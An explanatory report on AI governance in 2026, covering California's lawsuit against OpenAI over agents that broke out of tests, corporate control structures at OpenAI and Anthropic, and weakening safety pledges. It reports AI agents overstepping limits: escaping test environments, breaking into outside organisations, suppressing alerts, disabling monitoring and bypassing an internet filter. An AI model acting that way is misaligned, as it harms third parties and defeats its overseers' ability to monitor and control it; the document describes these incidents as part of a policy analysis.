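On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping while assuring the public that it kept its tests under strict control. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

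California claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Penalties for 80 violations would total $200,000 per defendant, which is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count far more, for instance by treating every misleading statement as a violation. Even then, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

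Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI itself had informed his office of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents in tests. Most of these incidents may have been minor, and outsiders can't calculate how often tests go wrong without knowing how many OpenAI ran. The complaint also cites an October report by OpenAI that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If so, the agents could attack the monitoring itself, and engineers who had designed it to catch weaker models may not have planned for that.

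OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened. It had published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA. He also said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

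Both sides can find support in OpenAI's technical report. The company admits that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, which helps Bonta, but the software flaws were unknown, which helps OpenAI. Much may depend on what the court thinks OpenAI had to foresee. OpenAI's staff could hardly have predicted the route the agents took, but by late May some knew that agents were getting around restrictions.

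Pusateri's point about other laboratories is partly right. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal one, had broken into three real organisations during tests that went back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, an ordinary mistake that would probably have done little harm with weaker models. Two leading developers had such failures within a few months, which doesn't excuse either company but does suggest that the problem is not peculiar to OpenAI's culture, contrary to what Bonta implies.

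### Ways to pay the debt down

A project can most easily reduce the burden a shortcut leaves for later maintainers when it takes the shortcut. The engineer who saves 10 days knows what he left out and which assumption makes that safe, and he can write both down in a few minutes. A dated list of these notes may be all a team of ten needs. Six years later, a new maintainer might need weeks to work out the same information from the code.

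A larger project can also give every safeguard and known shortcut a named owner. Without one, the work tends to be done by people who don't know the code well. In the open-source projects examined in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 67.5% of the changes that people made with AI came from contributors with no ownership of the code. Reviewers approved changes from low-ownership contributors faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. If 400 safeguards each took their owner two days a year, the total would be 800 days, or nearly four engineers' full-time work. The project would also need deputies, because relying on one person for something vital would roughly repeat OpenSSL's situation.

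An owner also needs the power to act. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that it would specify who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. The company expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Some harmless tests will stop as a result. If ten severe alerts a week led to pauses of two hours each, and nine were false, the project would lose 18 hours of testing a week, which seems a small loss compared with another break-in. But if there were hundreds of false alerts, staff would soon want a higher threshold.

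Expiry dates deal with exceptions that everyone has forgotten. Sculley and colleagues gave the example of Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, after a faulty update reactivated code it had stopped using years earlier. With an expiry date, somebody would have had to delete the code or explain why it should stay. However, renewals take time. If 500 exceptions expire every 90 days, staff face about 2,000 renewals a year, and at two hours each they would need more than two full-time people. Spending two minutes on each would take little staff time, but almost nothing would be checked. The project also has to decide what happens if nobody renews in time. It can safely close an unused route out of a test environment, but cutting off a hospital's access because somebody missed a reminder would be dangerous.

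Safeguards also need fresh approval when the models become more capable, even if the safeguards themselves haven't changed. This is hard to time, because a developer learns how capable a model is partly by running the tests that might be unsafe. The developer could assume that each new model is stronger than the last and run the first tests in its strictest environment. Approval before a public release would come too late, because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

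If a developer has a new model every two months and each approval takes two weeks, its strongest model is out of use for about a quarter of the time. OpenAI hopes to speed up such checks by having its own models regularly attack its research systems to test whether the controls still hold. These attacks could find weaknesses that a review on paper would miss. But they also require OpenAI to run capable attackers inside its own systems, so it will need someone responsible for that arrangement and fresh approvals for it.

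## What became of the founding structures of OpenAI and Anthropic?

A company can decide which engineer may pause a test more easily than it can decide who may overrule the chief executive about a release. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to settle the harder question while their companies were young, using legal structures that are rare among technology companies. Both structures have changed a great deal since, mostly when the companies needed money.

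### OpenAI's nonprofit and its profit cap

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers and investors founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody could vote the directors out for putting safety ahead of profit, but it also could not offer investors a return. The founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations. Meanwhile, the cost of training leading models kept rising.

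In March 2019, OpenAI therefore created a company that could take investment but stayed under the nonprofit's control. The company capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. If a $10 million first-round stake grew to $10 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $9 billion.

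The cap had no effect until an investment had grown a hundredfold, so investors still had the usual reasons to want fast growth. The public would get a share only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. A lower cap would have secured more for the public but might have attracted no investors. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds, although The Economist reported in 2023 that it had also agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times becomes about 620 times after ten years, and a $10 million stake could return $6.2 billion before the nonprofit received anything.

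The nonprofit's board kept its authority over the new company. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

### Why the board could not make Altman's dismissal last

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). They did not need anyone's permission, because no investor had a vote and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. Four days later, Altman was returning as chief executive and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

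The directors could choose who ran OpenAI, but they couldn't make anybody work for that person. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing and had a licence to much of its technology, so the staff could have continued similar work there. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of a company with almost no employees, while its former staff built the same models without a nonprofit overseeing them.

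Money was probably one reason the staff sided with Altman. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale depended on the company surviving. But the directors had given the staff little reason to trust them, and some people may have signed because their colleagues did. When OpenAI created the capped-profit company in 2019, it had about 100 employees, no famous product and no such sale to lose. The directors had the same legal power over the chief executive in 2023, but using it put far more at risk.

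Another board might have managed better by preparing a fuller explanation, finding a successor whom the staff respected, and speaking to Microsoft first. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said they had kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to work against them if he heard of it. She also said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Directors who depend on the chief executive for information may have to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting too long.

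An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, so the crisis did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous release. Directors who could point to a specific danger might keep more of their staff's support, but the release might also be worth more to the staff than any chief executive.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI's investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap on returns. In December 2024, the company proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have control. SoftBank could cut its planned investment by at least $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. Altman argued that a cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when many were competing.

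State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, so OpenAI's choice to start as a nonprofit in 2015 meant that it now had to satisfy those of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. The founders may not have foreseen this. After talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a California investigation of about a year and a half, which Bonta says won concessions on how OpenAI uses its charitable assets, on safety, and on staying in the state.

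OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a 26% stake in the new public benefit corporation. Under a memorandum of understanding with the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. This power does not depend on the size of its stake, so the Foundation would keep it even if OpenAI's planned stock-market listing diluted that stake.

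Whether the nonprofit gained or lost money by giving up the cap depends on how far OpenAI grows. Suppose, for simplicity, that the $10 million stake from the first round were the whole company:

| Growth of the stake | Value | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | $0.5 billion | Nothing | $0.13 billion |
| 100 times | $1 billion | Nothing | $0.26 billion |
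| 135 times | $1.35 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.35 billion |
| 1,000 times | $10 billion | $9 billion | $2.6 billion |

If the total value is V billion dollars, the nonprofit gets V − 1 billion with the cap and 0.26V billion without it. The two amounts are equal when V = 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The real difference is smaller at high values, because the cap was due to rise and the Foundation also received a right to more shares if the share price grows more than tenfold after 15 years. Even so, the nonprofit seems to have gained a larger share of the value if OpenAI is moderately successful and given up part of it if OpenAI is extremely successful, which is the case the founders designed the cap for.

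Under the memorandum, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers these protections stronger than those in earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she notes that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

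OpenAI has reduced this overlap a little. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Delaware's attorney general had also asked for a second such director within a year. In September 2026, a month before that deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led OpenAI's work on making language models follow human intentions. He can attend the company's board meetings but can vote only at the Foundation, which has the power to replace the company's directors. He understands the technology and doesn't rely entirely on executives to explain it, but he would still need to persuade a majority of the Foundation's board.

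Musk had tried to stop the restructuring in court. He left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024, claiming that the company had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, partly because it was unclear whether OpenAI had made him an enforceable promise. The suit had not undone the new structure by November 2026, when the Foundation still controlled the company. An attorney general can act for the public without proving, as a donor must, that the charity made a promise to them, which probably helps to explain why OpenAI changed its plan after talking to the two attorneys general.

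### Anthropic's trust before the listing

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and funded their company in the ordinary way, by selling shares to investors. The company added a mission lock later. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that in 2023, at the end of a funding round, the company created a class of stock, Class T, for a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic. Class T would let the trust elect more directors as time passed and the company raised more money, and a majority within four years. Investors also received a seat on the board.

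The trust's designers let a supermajority of stockholders amend it without the trustees' consent, in case the trustees misused their powers, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article. The required supermajority would grow over time, because the designers expected commitment to matter more as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew attention to this provision. Anthropic did not publish the required percentage. A few large investors might be able to reach 60%, but almost nobody could reach 95%.

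The trust acquired its majority more slowly in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 the trust could elect four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats was empty. The other directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and an investors' representative. If the board had split three to three between the trust's choices and the rest, Dario Amodei could have decided the vote, because the certificate of incorporation let the chief executive break a tie. However, directors don't have to vote in blocs, and the trust could have filled its empty seat.

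### What changed at the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 under a new set of rules:

| | Plan in 2023 | Early October 2026 | Listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trust's directors | A majority within four years | Four of seven, with one seat empty | Three, and a fourth only with the consent of a board committee |
| Other directors | At least one for investors | Two for common stockholders, one for investors | Three, in elections where the founders have 50.1% of the votes |
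| Who could override the trust | A supermajority of stockholders | Probably the same, under an unpublished agreement | The founders and employees together, as thezvi reads the prospectus |

Press accounts often simplify the first row. Stokel-Walker writes that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* also gives it a majority without qualification. Anthropic is more careful on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which states that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority.

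According to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, Anthropic's trust elects three directors by itself and nominates the seventh. Appointing or removing the seventh requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. A listed company normally needs independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because Nasdaq treats it as a "controlled company". It has used the exemption to give Daniela Amodei a seat on the committee, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL.

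The seventh seat can therefore decide a dispute between the trust and the founders. Suppose the trust wants to delay a release and the founders want to go ahead. The trust can replace its three directors with people who agree with it, and the founders can do the same with the three directors whom stockholders elect. Each side then needs the seventh vote. Only a person whom the trust nominates and the committee accepts can fill that seat, so the two sides have to agree on a candidate in advance, and neither can remove that person alone later. If they failed to agree and left the seat empty, the founders would again win the vote, provided Anthropic kept the rule that gives the chief executive a tie-breaking vote.

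NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and must work through the board. The trust would again need the votes of the seventh director and the three directors it chose. OpenAI's board needed only its own members' votes to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he was reinstated in less than a week.

The founders hold their special share, called Class F, through a joint company, and it carries 50.1% of the vote however little of Anthropic they own. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's holding at about 2%, but the amended prospectus lists about 245 million shares for him, which is closer to 1.4% of a company worth $2 trillion at the opening price of $111.50. Before the listing, the founders would have lost influence as Anthropic sold more shares,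 but now they can sell most of the company and keep their voting majority.

The new rules also changed who could override the trust. In 2023 stockholders, mostly outside investors, held that power. thezvi reads the new prospectus as giving it to the founders together with employees, who vote on certain matters through a separate Class E. Employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If that reading is right, outside investors can no longer remove the trust for holding back a profitable model, but the founders and employees together can. Anthropic's staff would then have a formal vote, which OpenAI's staff did not have when they forced its board to retreat.

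Changing the structure would still be difficult because, according to Stokel-Walker, it would take substantial agreement among several parties. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in the same article, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Under the company's published rules, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. This keeps investors out of the choice, but trustees with poor judgement could keep electing successors who share it.

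### When Anthropic's founders leave

The Class F share is not permanent. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days. At the end of the transition, Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them.

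Until then, fewer and fewer people could direct the founders' votes. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four of the seven can decide now. If the same majority rule applies after some leave, three can decide when five remain, and two when three remain. Two people could then cast most of the votes in a company worth over a trillion dollars, without anyone making a new decision to give them that power.

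After the founders' share ends, no one will have a built-in majority when stockholders elect their directors, and the board will divide into three groups that serve three-year terms. While the trust lasts, a buyer who acquired most of the shares could not replace most of a seven-member board. Without the trust, the buyer would still need at least two yearly elections to do so. thezvi expects the trust to run the company once the founders' share ends, but doubts that its members are the right people for AI safety, since he sees it mainly as a body for good corporate governance. The trustees may also be unprepared to make decisions if the founders have made them for years.

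Anthropic has also planned for the trust's failure. KSL reports that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions if the Class T stock ended up with someone who wasn't bound by the mission. However, that person could choose who carries out this duty.

### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, tried to add a protective structure after Google bought it in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had negotiated for years for more independence. They had proposed a legal form like those that nonprofit groups use, because they thought a single company should not control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring without agreeing.

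DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had covered the laboratory's losses, which came to about £477 million in 2019, and had written off £1.1 billion of its debt. The founders could have left, as OpenAI's staff later threatened to do, but Google would have kept the models and the computers. Google could also reasonably object that it had paid for the laboratory and that an independent DeepMind might have refused to share its results. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to develop its models faster.

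Anthropic created Class T when investors were eager to buy in and its founders could still set terms. DeepMind asked for independence after its sale to Google, when its founders had lost that advantage. But this compares only two companies, and DeepMind might have failed to find a buyer in 2014 if its founders had insisted on a trust. They did get Google to promise an ethics board as part of the sale. The Journal reported that Google's own executives made up most of the group that was to review DeepMind's work.

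### Who can say no to a release?

For a single release, the three developers currently have these arrangements:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who normally decides | The chief executive or someone he designates | Executives; the prospectus sets out no clear duty to ask the board | Executives |
| Who can overrule them | The Foundation's safety committee, directly | A majority of the board | Alphabet's board |
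| Who chooses the people with that power | The Foundation's board | The trust and the founders | Stockholders, among whom Google's two founders have most of the votes |
| Public case of such a body stopping a release | None known | None known | None known |

OpenAI's safety committee has the most direct power of these bodies because it can halt a particular model without first replacing any directors. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that he could not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. If the committee uses its power privately, executives may correct a model before launch without the public ever hearing of it. The public would also hear nothing if the committee approved every model. Publishing the number of releases the committee had delayed, without technical details, would distinguish the two cases at little commercial cost.

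An earlier check at OpenAI failed more simply, because it only worked if the companies asked for approval. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of their shared technology. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 with some users in India before the board approved it. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

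Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee whose members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both hold seats that the trust fills. They could warn the other directors about a model, but they would need at least two more votes to stop it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by the Associated Press, says the trust can't make everyday decisions, so if it disagrees with the directors it has to remove them, and it may not be able to remove a majority. Replacing directors could take weeks, and the company could publish a model in an afternoon, before the trust had finished.

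Refusing a release could also cost the OpenAI Foundation money. Its stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured. If its committee halted an important model and the company lost a tenth of its value, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion that it could have spent on charity. Its directors might honestly believe that the money would do more good than the delay. Anthropic's trustees don't face this choice, because Class T stock has no economic rights. They are therefore better placed to judge a release without thinking of money, but of the two bodies, only OpenAI's committee can stop one.

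OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each held a model back, though managers made those decisions. OpenAI kept the full version of its GPT-2 language model from the public for most of 2019 while it studied possible misuse. Google had conversational models before ChatGPT but was slow to release them, partly because it worried about their errors. Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 and used it for research before offering it to the public. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and won most of the early users, so Anthropic's restraint may have hurt its business, though nobody could have known how much when it decided to wait.

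These cases aren't evidence for any one structure. Google was an ordinary company, OpenAI was a nonprofit in charge of a capped-profit company for most of 2019, and Anthropic did not yet have its trust. All three held back models when no rival had a popular chatbot. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, within months of ChatGPT's success.

### Do the structures make a difference?

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google is a conventional corporation, OpenAI has gone from nonprofit to public benefit corporation, and Anthropic has combined a public benefit corporation with a trust. Lévesque finds that all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest. She attributes this to the cost of AI, because companies that must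 keep raising money for computing have to satisfy their funders, regardless of any language about humanity in their founding documents.

OpenAI's history supports her argument. It gave up the pure nonprofit because donations were too small, and then the profit cap because investors wanted ordinary shares. In 2023, staff with valuable shares and a partner with computing power defeated a board that answered to neither. Anthropic's case is less clear. It has raised vast sums and signed computing commitments that would be hard to pay for without growth, but its investors have lost formal power over the same period.

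Defenders of these structures can point to that loss. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports a warning in the prospectus that the arrangement could lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests, even in the long term. If the founders delay a model and the share price falls, public investors can't vote them out. Gadinis argues that when Musk bought Twitter, its directors had to accept an offer far above what their advisers thought the company was worth, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests before selling.

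Even with protection from investors, Anthropic still faces financial pressure. Its seven founders each hold roughly 240 million shares, worth about $27 billion at the opening price, so a 10% fall would make each of them about $2.7 billion poorer on paper. They have promised to give away most of their wealth, which weakens the personal incentive, but they may still want more to give. Anthropic also has to pay its suppliers and keep staff who own shares, and both groups still have influence even though the founders hold Class F.

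Founder control also protects founders when they are wrong. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold more than half of the votes at Alphabet, so Google's founders are about as safe from investors as Anthropic's, and DeepMind's bid for independence failed under them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, controls most of its votes, so he could ignore outside investors when they asked for more caution about children's safety. Meta resisted their proposals for years, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns.

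A group of seven ought to make fewer mistakes than one founder. If each of Anthropic's founders misjudged one release in ten, independently of the others, at least four would misjudge the same release only about once in 370 releases. If they always agreed, the group would still misjudge one in ten. The real rate must be somewhere between the two. The seven have worked together for years, left OpenAI together and share a view of AI, and two of them are siblings. Their votes are therefore probably a weaker check than seven independent votes would be.

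Evidence from three companies cannot fully support Lévesque's conclusion. If the companies behave alike, their structures may have no effect, or similar pressures may make a modest effect hard to see. The structures are also meant for rare conflicts in which safety would be very expensive, and such a conflict may not yet have reached the people with the power to decide it. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

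In one clear case, a founding choice changed an outcome against investors' wishes. OpenAI planned to remove the nonprofit's control but had to keep it, because the founders had made OpenAI a charity ten years earlier and two state attorneys general could enforce that choice. Unlike the directors in 2023, these officials did not depend on OpenAI's staff staying, so Microsoft could not undermine them by hiring the staff away. Bonta's later lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack suggests that his office is willing to oppose the company again. However, OpenAI still removed the profit cap, and another attorney general might have asked for less.

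Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general supervises its mission in that way. Under Delaware law, stockholders can sue if directors fail to balance profit with the public benefit. In an unlisted company they need 2% of the shares, which at Anthropic's offer price would have been worth about $30 billion, but in a listed company $2 million worth is enough. The listing has therefore made the duty much easier to enforce, although judges give directors wide latitude in striking that balance. People harmed by a bad release can't bring such a case unless they own enough shares.

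## Do safety promises hold when keeping them costs more?

AI developers also make safety promises that they can change unilaterally. Anthropic's board can rewrite the company's safety framework after consulting the trust, and can publish the new version on the day it takes effect. The worth of such a promise therefore depends largely on whether the company will still want to keep it when doing so becomes expensive.

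The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977) that the best promise to make may no longer be worth keeping when the time comes. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. If people believe this, they build elsewhere, and nobody needs a dam. But people can work out that the government would rather build dams than let a town flood, so they build on the plain anyway and get their dams. Economists call this time inconsistency. The government's best choice changes once the houses are there, even if its announcement was sincere and it has learned nothing new since.

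An AI developer has a similar problem if it promises to delay any model that it can't show to be safe. The promise helps it hire careful researchers, win cautious customers and persuade legislators that strict laws can wait. By the time it has to delay a model, the developer has already had many of these benefits but hasn't yet borne the cost of the delay. Growth makes the problem worse, because that cost rises with sales.

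### When does a delay cost more than a broken promise?

Suppose that breaking the promise costs a company $50 million in lost goodwill, whatever the company's size, and that a month's delay costs it 10% of that month's revenue. If annual revenue is R, the delay costs 0.1 × R/12, or R/120.

| Annual revenue | Cost of a month's delay | Cheaper for the company |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | About $8 million | Keeping the promise |
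| $6 billion | $50 million | No difference |
| $65 billion | About $540 million | Breaking the promise |

The last row is close to Anthropic's size in the third quarter of 2026. A company can move from the first row to the last quickly. Moran reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. On the example's assumptions, a month's delay would have cost about $28 million in 2025 and $369 million in 2026, so the same managers, with the same values, would have kept the promise in 2025 and broken it a year later.

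The example leaves out the harm that the delay avoids. If releasing the model now carries a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage, and a month's work would remove that risk, the delay prevents an expected $1 billion of damage at a cost of $540 million, which is clearly worthwhile for society. The company would choose to delay only if it expected to pay for at least about half of the damage, or gave the victims' losses at least about half the weight of its own.

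The penalty for breaking the promise may also not stay fixed at $50 million, because a bigger company has more reputation to lose. If a broken promise drives away customers who bring in 1% of annual revenue, the company with $65 billion in revenue loses $650 million, which is more than keeping the promise would cost. Both costs then rise in proportion to revenue, so growth doesn't change which is larger. Growth weakens a promise only if the penalty for breaking it grows more slowly than revenue. This seems likely for promises that most customers have never read, and less likely for a promise not to sell their private data.

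### How Google, OpenAI and Anthropic changed their promises

In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change by saying that AI had become a general technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should win. They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together, including on national security.

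Their argument is serious. A democracy under attack may need the best available AI to defend itself, and if the most careful developers refuse to help, its army will buy from less careful ones. Money was probably not the main motive. In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is tiny compared with Google's revenue. But the old rule was easier to check, because an employee can usually tell whether she is working on a weapon. Google still promises human oversight and benefits that substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, but it is harder for her to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

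In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The case for the clause is strongest when the harm is already easy to cause. If anyone can download a rival's model that explains how to grow a dangerous virus, OpenAI would protect few people by refusing to help legitimate biologists. However, OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions for an adjustment are met, possibly while under pressure from a rival's successful launch.

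Anthropic's change went furthest. It released its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer has this general pledge. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but can't commit to following alone.

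Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on every developer. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. In a post published with the new policy, Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe. But those tests didn't show that the models were dangerous, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. Governments had also moved slowly, and the research organisation RAND considered the strictest level of security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which are all a thief needs to have the model) "currently not possible". Anthropic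 could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Anthropic also says the old policy worked in some ways. To comply with it, the company built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and activated a stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. It found these safeguards manageable but doubted that the ones required at the next levels would be, and it changed the policy before reaching those levels.

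The theory of time inconsistency predicts that a company will keep a promise while doing so is easy and change it shortly before it becomes burdensome. But a company that had sincerely concluded that pausing alone was useless would do the same. Anthropic had anticipated competition, since earlier versions of its policy already allowed it to relax its commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. It had also hoped that governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time it needed the more burdensome ones, but they were not.

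*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. That seems right, because other people may rely on a promise that nobody intends to keep. GovAI also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

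Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a sufficiently powerful model and leaves out important information. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models are riskier, the board and the trust must both approve. These rules make it harder to take a risk quietly, but they don't require the company to stop, and it describes its safety goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

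### The pauses of 2026

If costs alone decided the matter, large developers would rarely hold anything back, yet in 2026 they did so several times.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in August in the training that prepares its newest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. That month, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause, covering most other training of its most capable models and their use of tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the wider pause to an agent that bypassed a filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press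 instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

| Action | Before or after an incident | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
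| OpenAI's August pause | After the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's August pause | After its models had broken into three organisations | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's September pause | After agents had evaded restrictions | OpenAI |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | After failed internal tests, but before a release | Anyone could see that the model wasn't on sale, but only OpenAI had the results |
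| Pledges to admit embedded evaluators | After the Hugging Face break-in | The evaluators, and the public through their reports |
| Anthropic's delayed training run, autumn 2026 | No incident, according to Anthropic | Anthropic, and possibly its evaluators |
| Amodei's statement on the day of the listing | No particular incident | Nobody yet, because he set no date or test |

Most of these actions came after something had gone wrong, and the worked example suggests why. An incident makes a company's customers, staff and regulators pay attention, so breaking its promises becomes more expensive. If the cost of breaking a promise rose from $50 million to $2 billion, the $65 billion company would accept a delay of more than three and a half months. The cost presumably falls again when people stop paying attention. So the pauses show that large developers can stop, but they are weaker evidence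 that a developer would stop for a danger that hasn't yet damaged its reputation.

It is also hard to tell how much OpenAI's September pause stopped. Its median researcher's use of agents jumped 62% in October, just after it announced the pause. Perhaps the pause ended quickly, or the researchers switched to less capable models. The pause could also have lowered the September figure, which would explain part of the increase.

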